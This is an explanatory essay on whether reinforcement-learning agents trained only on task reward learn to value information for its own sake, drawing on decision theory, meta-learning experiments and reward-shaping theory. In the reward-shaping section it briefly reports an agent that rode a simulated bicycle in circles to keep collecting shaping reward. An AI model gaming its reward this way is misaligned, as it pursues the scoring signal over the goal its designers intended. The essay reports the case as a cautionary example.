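# Do agents trained only on external reward come to value information for its own sake?

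## What would it mean for a trained agent to value information for its own sake?

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by scoring what it does. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. Agents trained this way often gather information before they act, because it helps them earn reward. A program that plays a strategy game may scout the map first, and a language model with a search engine may look something up before it answers, even if the designers rewarded only the win or the correct answer. It is less clear what happens when the information no longer helps. The agent may stop gathering it, or it may have learned in training to pursue information for its own sake, and will keep giving up reward to get it even when nothing depends on the answer.

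Philosophers say that something has instrumental value to someone who wants it for what it brings, and terminal value to someone who wants it for itself. An agent seeks information instrumentally if it seeks it only as far as it expects the information to raise reward. An agent values information terminally if it is disposed to give up reward for information that it can tell is useless for anything else it pursues.

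### The reward and the finished agent

Training produces a policy, the rule that turns an agent's observations into actions. The policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers that start out random. After each round, the training algorithm compares the reward with what such rounds usually bring. If the reward was higher than usual, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actions from that round slightly more likely in similar situations. After many rounds, the designers typically stop the algorithm and leave the weights fixed.

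Extrinsic reward is the training signal for success at the task, with nothing added for learning or novelty. Some designers do add something. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, describe Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal to reward an agent for improving its own predictions, which sends it looking for experiences it can learn from. That is an intrinsic reward: one computed from the agent's own learning, surprise or uncertainty and added by a designer or by an outer optimiser. If an agent with such a bonus hunts for novelty, it is doing what its training signal paid for, and its behaviour cannot show what extrinsic reward alone would have produced. (Barto and his co-authors doubt that any sharp line separates the two kinds of reward signal in animals. For an artificial agent the designer's code usually settles it.)

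The reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the agent's weights, so rewarding an agent with +1 for winning does not establish that it wants +1. Once the weights are fixed, the designers can delete the reward calculation and the network will behave as before, unless it receives the reward as an input. Such an input is common in meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent with memory over many tasks so that it learns to adapt within a new task while its weights stay fixed. Even then, the agent observes the reward but may not pursue it. What the finished agent pursues depends on the weights that training produced.

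Barto and colleagues make a similar distinction for animals. Exploration surely helped animals to survive and reproduce, but children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food or safety. They are therefore not exploring because they expect the benefits that led evolution to favour the trait. The parallel with a trained network is loose, because Barto and colleagues think evolution built in a separate reward signal for exploration, and a network trained on extrinsic reward has no such signal. The animal case does show that a process can favour a behaviour because of its benefits and still produce a creature that does it for a different reason.

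### What a hint is worth, and how much it tells

We can define the terms exactly with a small task. A ball is behind one of two doors, with equal odds for each. The agent gets a reward of +1 for opening the correct door and −1 for opening the wrong one. Before choosing, it can take a hint that names the correct door 85% of the time, but taking the hint reduces its reward by 0.1.

An agent that chooses blind averages zero. One that follows the hint averages 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−1) = 0.7. The hint is therefore worth 0.7 in reward, and after the price the agent comes out 0.6 ahead. In general, the value of information is the gain in expected reward from choosing after seeing a piece of information rather than before, leaving out its price:

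$$\text{VoI} = \sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[R \mid a, e_k] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[R \mid a]$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $a$ ranges over the available actions, and $e_k$ ranges over the agent's possible observations. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses the same definition, the best expected performance with a signal minus the best without it. The 0.7 is therefore the expected gain from the hint for an agent that chooses optimally, and an agent that chooses less well may gain less.

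This difference cannot be negative. In "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that will use it well. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and in the two-door task we can treat the reward as the utility. After any observation, the agent can still choose the act that looked best beforehand, and it will switch only if another act is better given what it has seen. Its expected utility is therefore at least as high after each possible observation as it would be without looking, and so it is at least as high on average. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs Good's proof and traces its forerunners, including a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. *Revelation Control* (2026) shows that information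 adds value if and only if no rule that ignores it is already optimal.

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* sets out several conditions for the theorem. The observation must be free, meaning that the agent spends no money or time on it and gives up no other opportunity. Making the observation must not affect anything on which the success of the agent's acts depends. The agent must revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule, then maximise expected utility, and must expect beforehand to do both. It must also be able to tell what it has observed. Ahmed and Salow argue that a glance at an unmarked clock that doesn't reveal the hand's exact position can predictably lead a careful bettor to make a losing bet. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) points out that the guarantee fails in games where a player's action changes the probabilities of the states, and *Can free evidence be bad?* shows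 that it does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs. These problems do not arise in the two-door task, because the hint does not move the ball, nobody reacts to its purchase, and the probabilities are precise.

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who prefers the novel for its suspense. He could learn the villain's name beforehand without effort or expense, but he sensibly declines because knowing would spoil the book. The proof's algebra still holds, but the example violates its assumption that knowing the answer leaves the worth of each act unchanged. An agent with a taste for information would violate that assumption in the opposite direction, because it would value knowing the answer regardless of what it did next. The formula above describes an agent that neither likes nor dislikes knowing, so it is the right baseline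 for identifying an agent that does either.

The other quantity is information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty from an observation, measured in bits, whether or not it affects reward. Dennis Lindley, as *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) recounts, took Claude Shannon's measure of mutual information and used it to say how informative an experiment is. Two equally likely doors make one bit of uncertainty. After the hint the odds are 85 to 15, and the uncertainty left over is

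$$-0.85\log_2 0.85 - 0.15\log_2 0.15 \approx 0.61 \text{ bits},$$

so the hint carries about 0.39 bits. Small changes to the task pull the two quantities apart:

| Version of the task | Value of the hint (reward) | Information gain (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As described | 0.7 | 0.39 |
| Rewards of +10 and −10 | 7 | 0.39 |
| Either door pays +1 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Ball behind the left door 90% of the time | 0 | 0.15 |

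In the last version, the agent starts out 90% sure the ball is behind the left door. A hint that names the other door lowers this only to about 61%, so the agent opens the left door whichever door the hint names, even though it has learned something about where the ball is.

*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that the gap between bits and value has no limit, using a construction in which an agent can learn one of two facts. For example, the first fact could be the result of a fair coin toss, where a wrong guess loses 0.01, and the second could be whether an event with a 10% chance happens, where a wrong guess loses 1. Learning the coin toss provides one bit and is worth 0.005, while learning about the event provides about 0.47 bits and is worth 0.1. An agent that chose by bits would pick the fact worth a twentieth as much, and lowering the stake on the coin can make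 that ratio arbitrarily small. However, when stakes are bounded, a nearly uninformative observation cannot be worth much. Tuisov's upper bound for the two doors is about 0.74, and the hint is worth nearly that much.

The two measures are equal in some tasks. Suppose the agent had to state a probability for each door, and its score were the logarithm (to base 2) of the probability it gave to the right one. The hint would then be worth exactly its information gain, 0.39, and Tuisov proves the equality for every task scored this way. Such a task can't show whether an agent also values information for its own sake, because the score already rewards every bit.

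### Four reasons to buy a useless hint

Suppose either door gives a reward of +1, and the agent still keeps requesting a hint that reduces its reward by 0.1. It ends every round with 0.9 when it could have had 1. There are at least four quite different possible explanations for this behavior.

The agent may value information as an end in itself. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) describes a reader who loses sleep to finish a novel, wanting to know, for instance, how dark fluid came to be splashed on a white wall in the story. The answer won't affect anything else in the reader's life. But the reader may be after the pleasure of reading rather than the answer. If a friend offers to explain the stain and the reader refuses to listen, the reader cared about the suspense.

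The agent may also seek information out of habit. A familiar situation triggers the behavior, regardless of what the information is worth or whether the agent learns anything from it. For example, a man might glance at the kitchen clock on his way out of the house even though he knows it stopped last week.

An agent may also seek useless information because it wrongly believes, often from its training, that the information will bring reward. From outside, this looks the same as valuing information for its own sake. For example, a racegoer keeps paying a tipster whose forecasts were good for years, not knowing that they became worthless when he lost his contact at the stables. Good's theorem does not rule out her mistake, since, as Ahmed and Salow stress, it shows only that listening is better in expectation, by the listener's own prior beliefs. A trained network is an obvious candidate for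 this error. If the two doors gave different rewards in every training round, the network may treat them as different in a round where their rewards are the same.

Finally, an agent may pay for useless information out of incompetence. Suppose a newcomer to a card game pays to see a card that can no longer affect the hand. He knows all the rules he needs to work that out but fails to put them together. Ahmed and Salow mention work by the economist John Geanakoplos that traces failures of Good's theorem to faults in handling information, such as forgetting it or taking a signal at face value. The line between incompetence and a mistaken expectation is not sharp. Roughly, the racegoer would stop if someone told her the truth, whereas the card player already has the facts he needs but doesn't draw the right conclusion from them. He would probably also play badly when there is no card to buy.

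### A definition by what the agent would do

Some programs contain an explicit utility function, so a reader can check the code to see whether it assigns value to information. This isn't possible with a policy network, which has no explicit utility function and whose weights are unlabeled. If "values information for its own sake" is to mean anything for such a network, it should be a claim about what the network would do across a range of situations.

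Decision theory has long attributed utilities in this way. As Torsell explains, Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if an agent's preferences among a rich enough set of acts obey a few rules of coherence, some probability function and utility function together represent those preferences. The agent need not store either function. Ahmed and Salow make the point with the old example of Chrysippus's dog, which comes to three paths, smells no quarry on two of them, and sets off down the third. People call that rational, given what the dog believes, without requiring the dog to know that it has beliefs.

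Two dispositions matter most in judging whether an agent values information for its own sake. The first is a willingness to give up reward for it. Taking information without giving anything up shows very little, because an agent could do so for many reasons. An instrumental agent is at worst indifferent to such information. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) also presents a parallel theorem, due to Graham Oddie, that gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of one's beliefs, so an agent that cared only about accuracy would take the information too. Giving up reward shows more, and an agent's information weight, β, is the amount of reward it would give up for one bit of otherwise useless information. If its interest in information is purely instrumental, β is zero.

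The second disposition is to find new means of getting the same information. Ady and colleagues observe that a curious reader can satisfy the same curiosity by reading on or by asking someone who has finished the book. Suppose the hint button stops working, but the agent can see behind the doors by walking to a window, at a small penalty. An agent that wants to know where the ball is has a reason to walk there, while an agent that only has a habit of pressing the button does not. An agent that wants to know should also lose interest in the button if it only repeats a hint the agent already has, since the repetition adds no information.

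Neither disposition is enough alone. An agent acting from habit also gives up 0.1 a round, and an instrumental agent will find its way to the window whenever the ball matters for its reward. The definition requires both together, in cases where the agent can tell that the information is useless. The agent's behaviour can also show whether it can tell. Suppose it has settled on the left door, hears the hint name the right door, and still would not give up 0.05 to switch. It has then learned that both doors give the same reward, so a mistaken belief about the doors no longer explains why it gave up reward for the hint.

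One objection is that any record of a network's behaviour, however erratic, maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns high utility to whatever the network did. Saying that the network values information would then add nothing to saying that it bought hints on certain occasions, except a misleading suggestion of an inner life. Savage's theorem is of limited help because it assumes coherent preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, and no experimenter will collect all of those from a network.

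The dispositional claim does more than summarize the record of the agent's purchases, because it makes predictions that can turn out false. It predicts that the agent will walk to the window the first time the button fails, and that it will not buy the same hint twice. A utility function fitted afterwards to the purchases predicts neither. The claim does not depend on whether the agent has experiences or stores a goal in its weights, so evidence against either is not evidence against the claim.

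The objection is still partly right. Any finite set of tests will fit more than one description equally well, so claims about what an agent values remain provisional. Some networks may also have no stable pattern to find. If an agent gives up reward for useless hints when the doors are blue but not when they are green, even though it could learn the same things in both cases, then it is no longer useful to talk about what that agent values. It would be better to describe which inputs trigger the choice.

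## How does reward alone produce information-seeking?

In the two-door task, training on reward can turn a network that acts at random into one that buys the hint, even though the reward includes nothing for buying it. At first the network buys the hint in some rounds and not others, and when it has the hint it opens the named door only about half the time, so buying lowers its average reward by 0.1. However, rounds in which it buys the hint and follows it average 0.6, and rounds in which it buys the hint and opens the other door average −0.8, so the training algorithm makes following more likely. If the network follows the hint with probability $q$, the hint adds $0.7(2q-1)$ to its average reward, which exceeds the 0.1 price once $q$ passes about 57%. After that, rounds with a hint average more than rounds without one, and the algorithm makes buying more likely too.

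The network has to start using the hint before reward can reinforce buying one. Until then, the algorithm slightly discourages buying, and if the price were much higher, the network might stop buying hints before it had learned how to use them.

### Training over many tasks

The hint helps for one round only. Information can be worth much more to an agent that stays in the same task for a while, and meta-reinforcement learning trains agents for that situation. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, introduced versions of it for deep neural networks. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

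1. The training program draws a task at random from a family of related tasks.
2. The agent attempts the task several times. Each attempt is an episode, and the run of episodes in one task is a block. The agent's memory carries over from one episode to the next, and its inputs include its last action and the reward that followed.
3. The program credits each action with the reward that comes after it, including reward from later episodes, usually at some discount.
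4. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions with more credit become more likely. The program then clears the agent's memory and draws another task.
5. After many tasks, the designers freeze the weights and test the agent on new ones.

*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) describes this as two loops. The slow outer loop changes the weights, and in the fast inner loop the agent learns within a task using only its memory. Wang and colleagues demonstrated the inner loop on bandit problems, which offer a choice of slot-machine arms with unknown odds. They trained a network on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, then froze its weights. On new bandits, the network lost less reward to bad pulls than two standard hand-designed methods did. When they removed the reward from its inputs, it did no better than chance, because it could no longer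 tell which arm was giving reward.

Duan and colleagues gave an agent two episodes in each maze, with +1 for reaching a target and a loss of 0.04 for every step. In small mazes its successful routes averaged 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second, so it was searching first and then using what it had found. Occasionally it forgot where the target was and searched again in the second episode, which someone who watched only those episodes might mistake for a liking for exploration.

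### A costly action that reveals the task

An agent trained only on reward can also learn to choose an action that gives little reward but is informative. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, each task was a bandit with eleven arms and only five pulls. Nine arms gave a reward of 1, and one target arm, chosen at random for each task, gave 5. The eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the target. For example, a reward of 0.2 meant that the target was arm 2.

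On the first pull, the eleventh arm pays 0.55 on average, while a random choice among the other ten pays 1.4. If the training algorithm credited each pull only with its own reward, the network would learn to avoid the eleventh arm. But an agent that pulls it first and uses that payout to identify the target collects 5 on each of the four remaining pulls, for an average total of 20.55. An agent that ignores the eleventh arm and tries the others in turn until it finds the target averages 11. Wang and colleagues discounted later reward by a fifth per pull, which lowers the two totals to about 12.4 and 6.8, but using the eleventh arm still earns more. The trained agent pulled the informative arm once and then the target every time.

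The network first had to pull that arm by chance. Wang and colleagues made this more likely by adding an entropy term, which favours unpredictable choices, to the training objective. They reduced the term to zero over the course of training. This departs slightly from training on extrinsic reward alone, but the term favoured randomness in general and gave the agent nothing extra for learning where the target was.

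In theory, the best possible agent for such a task is purely instrumental. Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it gives up immediate reward for information if and only if doing so leads to higher expected reward in the long run. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem guaranteeing that training will find this optimum, although networks often come close in practice. If the game above lasted for a single pull, choosing the informative arm would reduce the agent's reward by 0.85 with no later benefit, so an instrumental agent that knew the game's length would skip it. Experimenters can check whether a trained agent behaves this way by changing the length of the game after training.

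### Three proposed conditions

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) proposed three conditions for exploration to emerge from an objective that includes no incentive to explore. The environment must have recurring structure, so that what the agent learns now is still true later. The agent must have enough memory to carry that information forward. And training must credit early actions with reward that arrives much later.

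Rentschler and Roberts took Llama 3.2 3B, a small pretrained language model, and trained it further by deep Q-learning. In this method the network estimates how much reward will follow from each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. They generated the training data with uniformly random actions, so training did include exploration, and "exploitation only" describes just the objective.

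The experiments used three-armed bandits and Frozen Lake, a small grid in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. In Frozen Lake, the agent earned $1/t$ for reaching the goal at step $t$, so faster routes paid more. After every episode, the program had a fixed chance of drawing a new task, which set the average length of a block of episodes on the same task. A score of 0 means the agent did as well as random action, and 1 means it matched an oracle that knows the task.

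| Average block length (episodes) | Three-armed bandit | Frozen Lake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

Cutting the agent's memory had a similar effect. In the bandit, the score was 0.792 with a memory of 256 tokens (the units in which the network reads its history), 0.547 with 64, and −0.052 with 32. Frozen Lake episodes take more steps and fill the memory sooner, and there the score fell from 0.670 with 1,024 tokens to 0.120 with 256 and zero with 64.

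Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears without recurring structure or memory. I think the scores support a weaker conclusion, because the paper judges exploration mainly by reward. When a block lasts one episode on average, most of what the agent finds out is out of date by the next episode, so its score must fall to about chance whether or not it keeps exploring. An agent with almost no memory can't use its discoveries either. The experiment shows that information stopped increasing reward, but an agent that kept seeking it for its own sake would have scored just as badly.

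High reward does not show that an agent explores, either. Duan and colleagues compared several rules on bandits with five arms and 100 pulls. A greedy rule, which always pulls the arm with the best average so far, earned 74.8, while random pulling earned 49.9 and the best method earned 78.7. With only ten pulls, the greedy rule came within 0.1 of the best score. Rentschler and Roberts did not compare their agent with a purely greedy rule. They also filled the agent's memory with a record of random actions before each test. To the extent that this record came from the task under test, the agent could score well by exploiting information it had not gathered. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that language models trained by reinforcement learning on bandits improved mostly through more sophisticated exploitation, although one of the training signals rewarded them for imitating a standard exploration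 algorithm.

The record of where the agent went in Frozen Lake is more direct evidence, but it is mixed. Over ten runs in one grid, the agent spent 85% of the first three episodes on the starting square and the square below it. From the eighth episode on, it spent 73% of its time on those squares, and by then it was reaching the goal. Rentschler and Roberts interpret this pattern as exploration spreading outwards from the start. They also report runs in which the agent kept walking into walls, and others in which it found the goal early by luck and stopped exploring.

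### Exploration without a motive

To test their third condition, Rentschler and Roberts removed all credit for later episodes. An agent trained this way has no reason to sacrifice reward now for the next episode, so they expected exploration to vanish. In the bandit, the agent did about as well as before. In Frozen Lake, its score fell from 0.670 to 0.408, still far above chance. There, however, the agent still received credit for later steps within the same episode.

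They explain the bandit result by a resemblance to Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. A Thompson sampler keeps a probability distribution over how good each arm might be. For each pull, it draws one guess per arm from these distributions, chooses the arm with the highest guess, and updates the distributions based on the result.

For example, suppose one arm has paid out on six of its ten pulls, another is untried, and the sampler began by treating all odds as equally likely. The first arm's expected payout is now 0.58 and the second's is 0.50, so a greedy rule would always choose the first. The Thompson sampler chooses the second about 42% of the time, because its guesses for that arm vary widely and are sometimes high. If the second arm then fails to pay, the figure drops to 19%, and to 10% after another failure. The sampler explores a lot at first and less as it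 learns, without ever calculating the value of the information.

A network trained by deep Q-learning normally estimates an action's average reward and does not draw guesses from a distribution. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that their network's estimates nevertheless varied irregularly with the long history in its memory. Slightly different histories would then lead to different choices, much as if the network had drawn its estimates at random. They call this pseudo-Thompson sampling. As evidence, they ran the agent repeatedly on the same bandit with different random histories and found that its choices differed between runs at first and then converged.

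That evidence is suggestive at best. A greedy agent's early choices would also differ between runs, because different arms would look best in different random histories, and its choices could converge as evidence accumulated. A better test would give the agent histories in which two arms have the same average reward but one has been pulled far fewer times. Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that they have not established the mechanism theoretically.

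If they are right, some exploration is neither instrumentally nor terminally motivated. On the last pull of a block, nothing the agent learns can help it. A Thompson sampler in the example above would still choose the untried arm 42% of the time, giving up 0.08 in expected reward each time, and an observer could mistake this for curiosity. But the same sampler would never buy the hint in the two-door task, because in any world it might guess, opening a door immediately earns more reward than buying a hint first. It would not pull the informative arm in Wang and colleagues' experiment either, since that arm never gives the highest reward. When they ran Thompson sampling on that task, with full knowledge of how the program generated the tasks, it searched through the possible target arms instead. An agent that tries unfamiliar options but ignores those whose only benefit is information is not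 seeking information in either sense.

### Language models that get several attempts

The third condition seems to matter more in longer tasks. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, another small language model, to maximise reward over up to three attempts at the same task. After each failed attempt, the model wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong and could read it during the next attempt. The researchers compared this model with a Qwen3-4B trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on independent attempts, using the same total number of attempts. The results below use the strongest of the ordinary training methods for comparison.

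| Task | Training | Solved on first attempt | Solved within three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MineSweeper | ordinary | 52.0% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper | across attempts | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop (online shopping) | ordinary | 73.4% | 75.2% |
| Webshop (online shopping) | across attempts | 67.8% | 89.1% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | ordinary | 41.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | across attempts | 42.4% | 55.9% |

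In MineSweeper and Webshop, the agent trained across attempts did worse at first and much better later, as we would expect if it used the first attempt partly to gather information. But in Sokoban the whole board is visible, so the agent's improvement over three attempts could not come from uncovering hidden information. It may have learned from its failed plans or just tried a different plan each time. Jiang and colleagues also measured exploration by how varied the agent's action sequences were. Training across attempts preserved more variety than ordinary training, but the untrained model was the most varied of all and solved few tasks, so variety is a poor measure of information-seeking.

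Language models also bring habits and expectations from pretraining to a task. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) gave the arms of a bandit meaningful names and found that models explored less when the names suggested which arm was good. This helped when the names matched the rewards and seriously hurt performance when they did not. Models also explored substantially more when rewards were negative than when they were positive but otherwise equivalent. Subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves the value of information unchanged, because both terms in its formula fall equally. The paper's explanation is that models expect rewards on the scale common in their pretraining data, which would mean the extra exploration comes from a mistaken expectation. A pretrained agent's exploration, including that of Rentschler and Roberts's Llama agent, may therefore not come from the task reward. The networks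 that Duan and Wang trained in 2016 had no pretraining, so they are better evidence of what reward can do by itself.

### When training never finds the useful action

Reward can only strengthen what an agent sometimes does. Zintgraf and colleagues built a task in which this matters. A treasure lies somewhere on a circle around a mountain, and the agent has 100 steps to find it. It earns 10 for each step at the treasure and loses about 5 for each step elsewhere. On the mountain it loses up to 0.5 more per step, but from the top it can see where the treasure is. Climbing to look and then going straight to the treasure earns more on average than walking around the circle until the agent reaches it. The extra penalty for climbing is small, since arriving one step sooner is worth about 15.

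Agents trained without an exploration bonus never learned to climb the mountain. These agents used the method of Duan and colleagues or one of two later methods, including one that had access to the treasure's true position during training. They all walked around the circle instead, which is a worse way to find out where the treasure is. Climbing increases reward only if the agent reaches the top, interprets the coordinates that appear there, remembers them and walks to the right place. Until the agent can do all of this, climbing lowers its reward, so training discourages it. The two-door task has a much milder form of the same difficulty, because the agent only has to learn to open the door named in the hint.

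Zintgraf and colleagues solved the problem with HyperX, which adds two bonuses during training. One rewards new combinations of place and belief, and the other rewards visits to places where the agent's model makes poor predictions. At first the agent climbed up and stayed there because the second bonus was high at the top, and its performance dropped. Later, in all ten training runs, it learned to look and then go to the treasure. Because the bonuses are intrinsic rewards, this success does not count as a result of extrinsic reward alone, even though Zintgraf and colleagues phased the bonuses out during training.

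A second experiment helps to explain the failure. A simulated robot had to run either forwards or backwards, without being told which, and could earn reward only after going some distance from its starting point. The best strategy was to run far enough in one direction to find out, and turn around if it was wrong. Zintgraf and colleagues gave one agent the exact probabilities of the two directions at every step, so it did not have to learn how to interpret the evidence. It still failed, scoring −3.0 on average, compared with 824 when it had the bonus for new combinations of place and belief. It failed because, without the bonus, it did not go far enough during training to learn that the evidence was worth getting.

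## Why can behaviour in training not reveal the motive?

During training, information usually helps an agent earn reward, so an agent that wants only the reward and an agent that also wants the information often do the same things. We can work out how different their motives could be in the two-door task, where the hint is worth 0.7 in reward and carries 0.39 bits. An agent with information weight β, the reward it would give up for one otherwise useless bit, buys the hint when

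$$0.7 + 0.39\beta > \text{price}.$$

This rule assumes that the agent correctly judges how the hint will affect its reward, and that β applies only to what it learns before opening a door. The figures for the two doors below are calculated, not measured in trained agents.

Some designers choose such a weight deliberately. *Information Particle Filter Tree* describes a planning algorithm whose objective is a weighted combination of the original reward and expected information gain. Nobody chooses β for a network trained only on extrinsic reward, so any limits on β must come from the training.

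### Training at a single price

Under the rule, every agent with β above about −1.54 buys the hint at the training price of 0.1. An agent with β = 0 buys it for the reward. An agent with β = 5 also buys it, and would pay almost 2 for a useless hint. An agent with β = −1 dislikes information enough to pay 0.39 to avoid a useless hint, but it still buys the hint in training because the 0.7 in reward outweighs the dislike and the price together.

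All these agents buy the hint every time, open the door it names, and average 0.6. Because their actions and rewards are the same, the training algorithm has no basis for raising or lowering β, however long training lasts. Someone with the complete training record could not tell the agents apart either.

### Training at many prices

Now suppose the price varies from round to round, with every price between 0 and 1 equally likely. The best policy buys whenever the price is below 0.7. An agent with a positive β also buys at prices just above 0.7, up to 0.7 + 0.39β, and loses the difference between the price and 0.7 each time. Averaged over all rounds, its loss is

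$$\int_{0.7}^{0.7+0.39\beta} (p-0.7)\,dp = \frac{(0.39\beta)^2}{2},$$

provided that 0.7 + 0.39β is no more than 1. The best policy gains an average of 0.245 per round from hints, which gives a scale for the losses.

| β | Highest price the agent pays | Average loss per round | Share of the 0.245 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.0008 | 0.3% |
| 0.256 | 0.80 | 0.005 | 2% |
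| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.019 | 8% |
| 0.77 or more | 1.00 | 0.045 | 18% |

An agent with a β of 0.256 is just willing to pay 0.1 for a hint when both doors give the same reward. An agent could therefore have a noticeable preference for useless information and lose only 2% of what hints are worth in training. Varying the price of hints selects against this preference, but only weakly when β is small, because the loss shrinks with the square of β. The loss stops growing once β passes 0.77, because the agent then buys at every price.

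Chance makes a small loss harder for training to correct. With β = 0.256, the agent makes a mistake only when the price is between 0.7 and 0.8, which happens in one round in ten, and it then loses 0.05 on average. But the reward from opening a door is either +1 or −1, so rewards vary from round to round by far more than 0.05. We would need about 2,400 rounds of buying and 2,400 of not buying in that price range, or about 48,000 rounds in all, for the difference in average reward to be twice its standard error. Halving β raises the total eightfold, to nearly 400,000. The same noise slows down a training algorithm, even though it doesn't run significance tests. Long training could still remove a small β.

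Some experimental evidence suggests that reward can reduce excessive exploration. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) trained a network on two-armed bandits of ten pulls each, in which one arm gave a reward 10% of the time and the other 90%. Even without any bonus, the network tried fewer arms as training went on. They conclude that it had at first overestimated the value of trying more arms. However, an untrained network acts nearly at random and would try both arms anyway, so the result is better evidence of the effect of training than of what the network had valued.

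### The same price limit for different reasons

When prices vary, the training record can show that an agent pays too much, but not why. An agent that stops buying at 0.80 might have a β of 0.256, or it might have no taste for information and wrongly believe that the hint is right 90% of the time, which would make the hint worth exactly 0.8 in reward.

Two errors can also cancel out. Suppose an agent believes the hint is right only 80% of the time. By its own estimate, the hint is worth 0.6 in reward and carries 0.28 bits. If its β is 0.36, it will trade up to 0.7 in reward for the hint, the same limit as the best policy. It loses nothing in training, so training at this one level of accuracy corrects neither its mistaken belief nor the value it places on information itself. To stop the errors cancelling, training would have to vary the accuracy or the rewards as well as the amount charged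 for the hint.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, by Eck, Soh and colleagues, describes a case in which bonuses for gaining information compensated for short-sighted planning. An agent had to check rocks of unknown quality, sample the good ones and leave the area. It earned 10 for sampling a good rock, lost 10 for sampling a bad one and earned 10 for leaving. When it planned only a few steps ahead, it often left early for the certain 10 and missed the good rocks. Adding bonuses that favoured learning about the rocks raised its actual reward when it planned the fewest steps ahead. These bonuses were intrinsic rewards, but the experiment shows that an agent that fails to foresee what information will bring can earn more reward by acting as if it valued information.

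### Information bonuses that cancel out

So far β has applied only to information that arrives before the agent opens a door. If the agent values information from every source, varying the price may not select against that taste at all. The reason comes from the theory of reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards during training to guide an agent towards its goal.

Careless shaping can backfire. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal, but did not penalise it for riding away. As Klassen (2016) recounts in a lecture on reward shaping, the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected the extra reward on each lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to avoid such failures. The designer gives every situation $s$ a number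 $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential when it moves to the next situation $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, and at γ = 1 they count in full. The agent then earns a bonus for moving to a higher potential and loses the same amount when it moves back, so riding in a circle earns no net bonus. Ng and colleagues proved that under suitable conditions these bonuses never change which policies are best. They also proved that, unless the designer can assume more about the environment, any other bonus may change the best policies, except one that simply rescales the reward.

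The proof depends on a cancellation. If we add up the bonuses over an episode of $N$ steps, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, sets out:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Only the first and last potentials remain. The agent's actions can't affect the first, so the bonus can influence the best policy only through the last.

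Lidayan and colleagues extended the theorem to potentials that depend on everything the agent has observed, so the potential can measure what the agent knows. If $H$ is the agent's remaining uncertainty in bits, $\Phi = -\beta H$ and γ = 1, the agent earns β for every bit it learns at each step. Its total over an episode is $\beta(H_0 - H_N)$, where $H_0$ and $H_N$ are its initial and final uncertainty.

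In the original two-door task, the reward of +1 or −1 reveals where the ball was, so the agent goes from one bit of uncertainty to none whether or not it buys the hint. If it buys, it learns an average of 0.39 bits from the hint and 0.61 from the door. Otherwise, it learns the whole bit from the door. Its information bonus is β either way, so the bonus doesn't affect whether buying is worthwhile.

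An agent that valued all these bits equally would therefore buy at exactly the same prices as an instrumental agent, even if its β were enormous. Varying the price would not reveal this taste or select against it. (If the agent discounted later bits but received no compensation for the delay, it would have a reason to pay a little extra to learn sooner.)

### Uncertainty left at the end

The cancellation does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same when the agent's choices affect how much it knows at the end. Suppose both doors give +1. Opening one no longer tells the agent where the ball was, so it ends with one bit of uncertainty if it skips the hint and an average of 0.61 bits if it buys the hint. Buying therefore adds 0.39β to its information bonus, and with any β above 0.256 the agent will give up 0.1 reward for a hint that cannot help it earn more.

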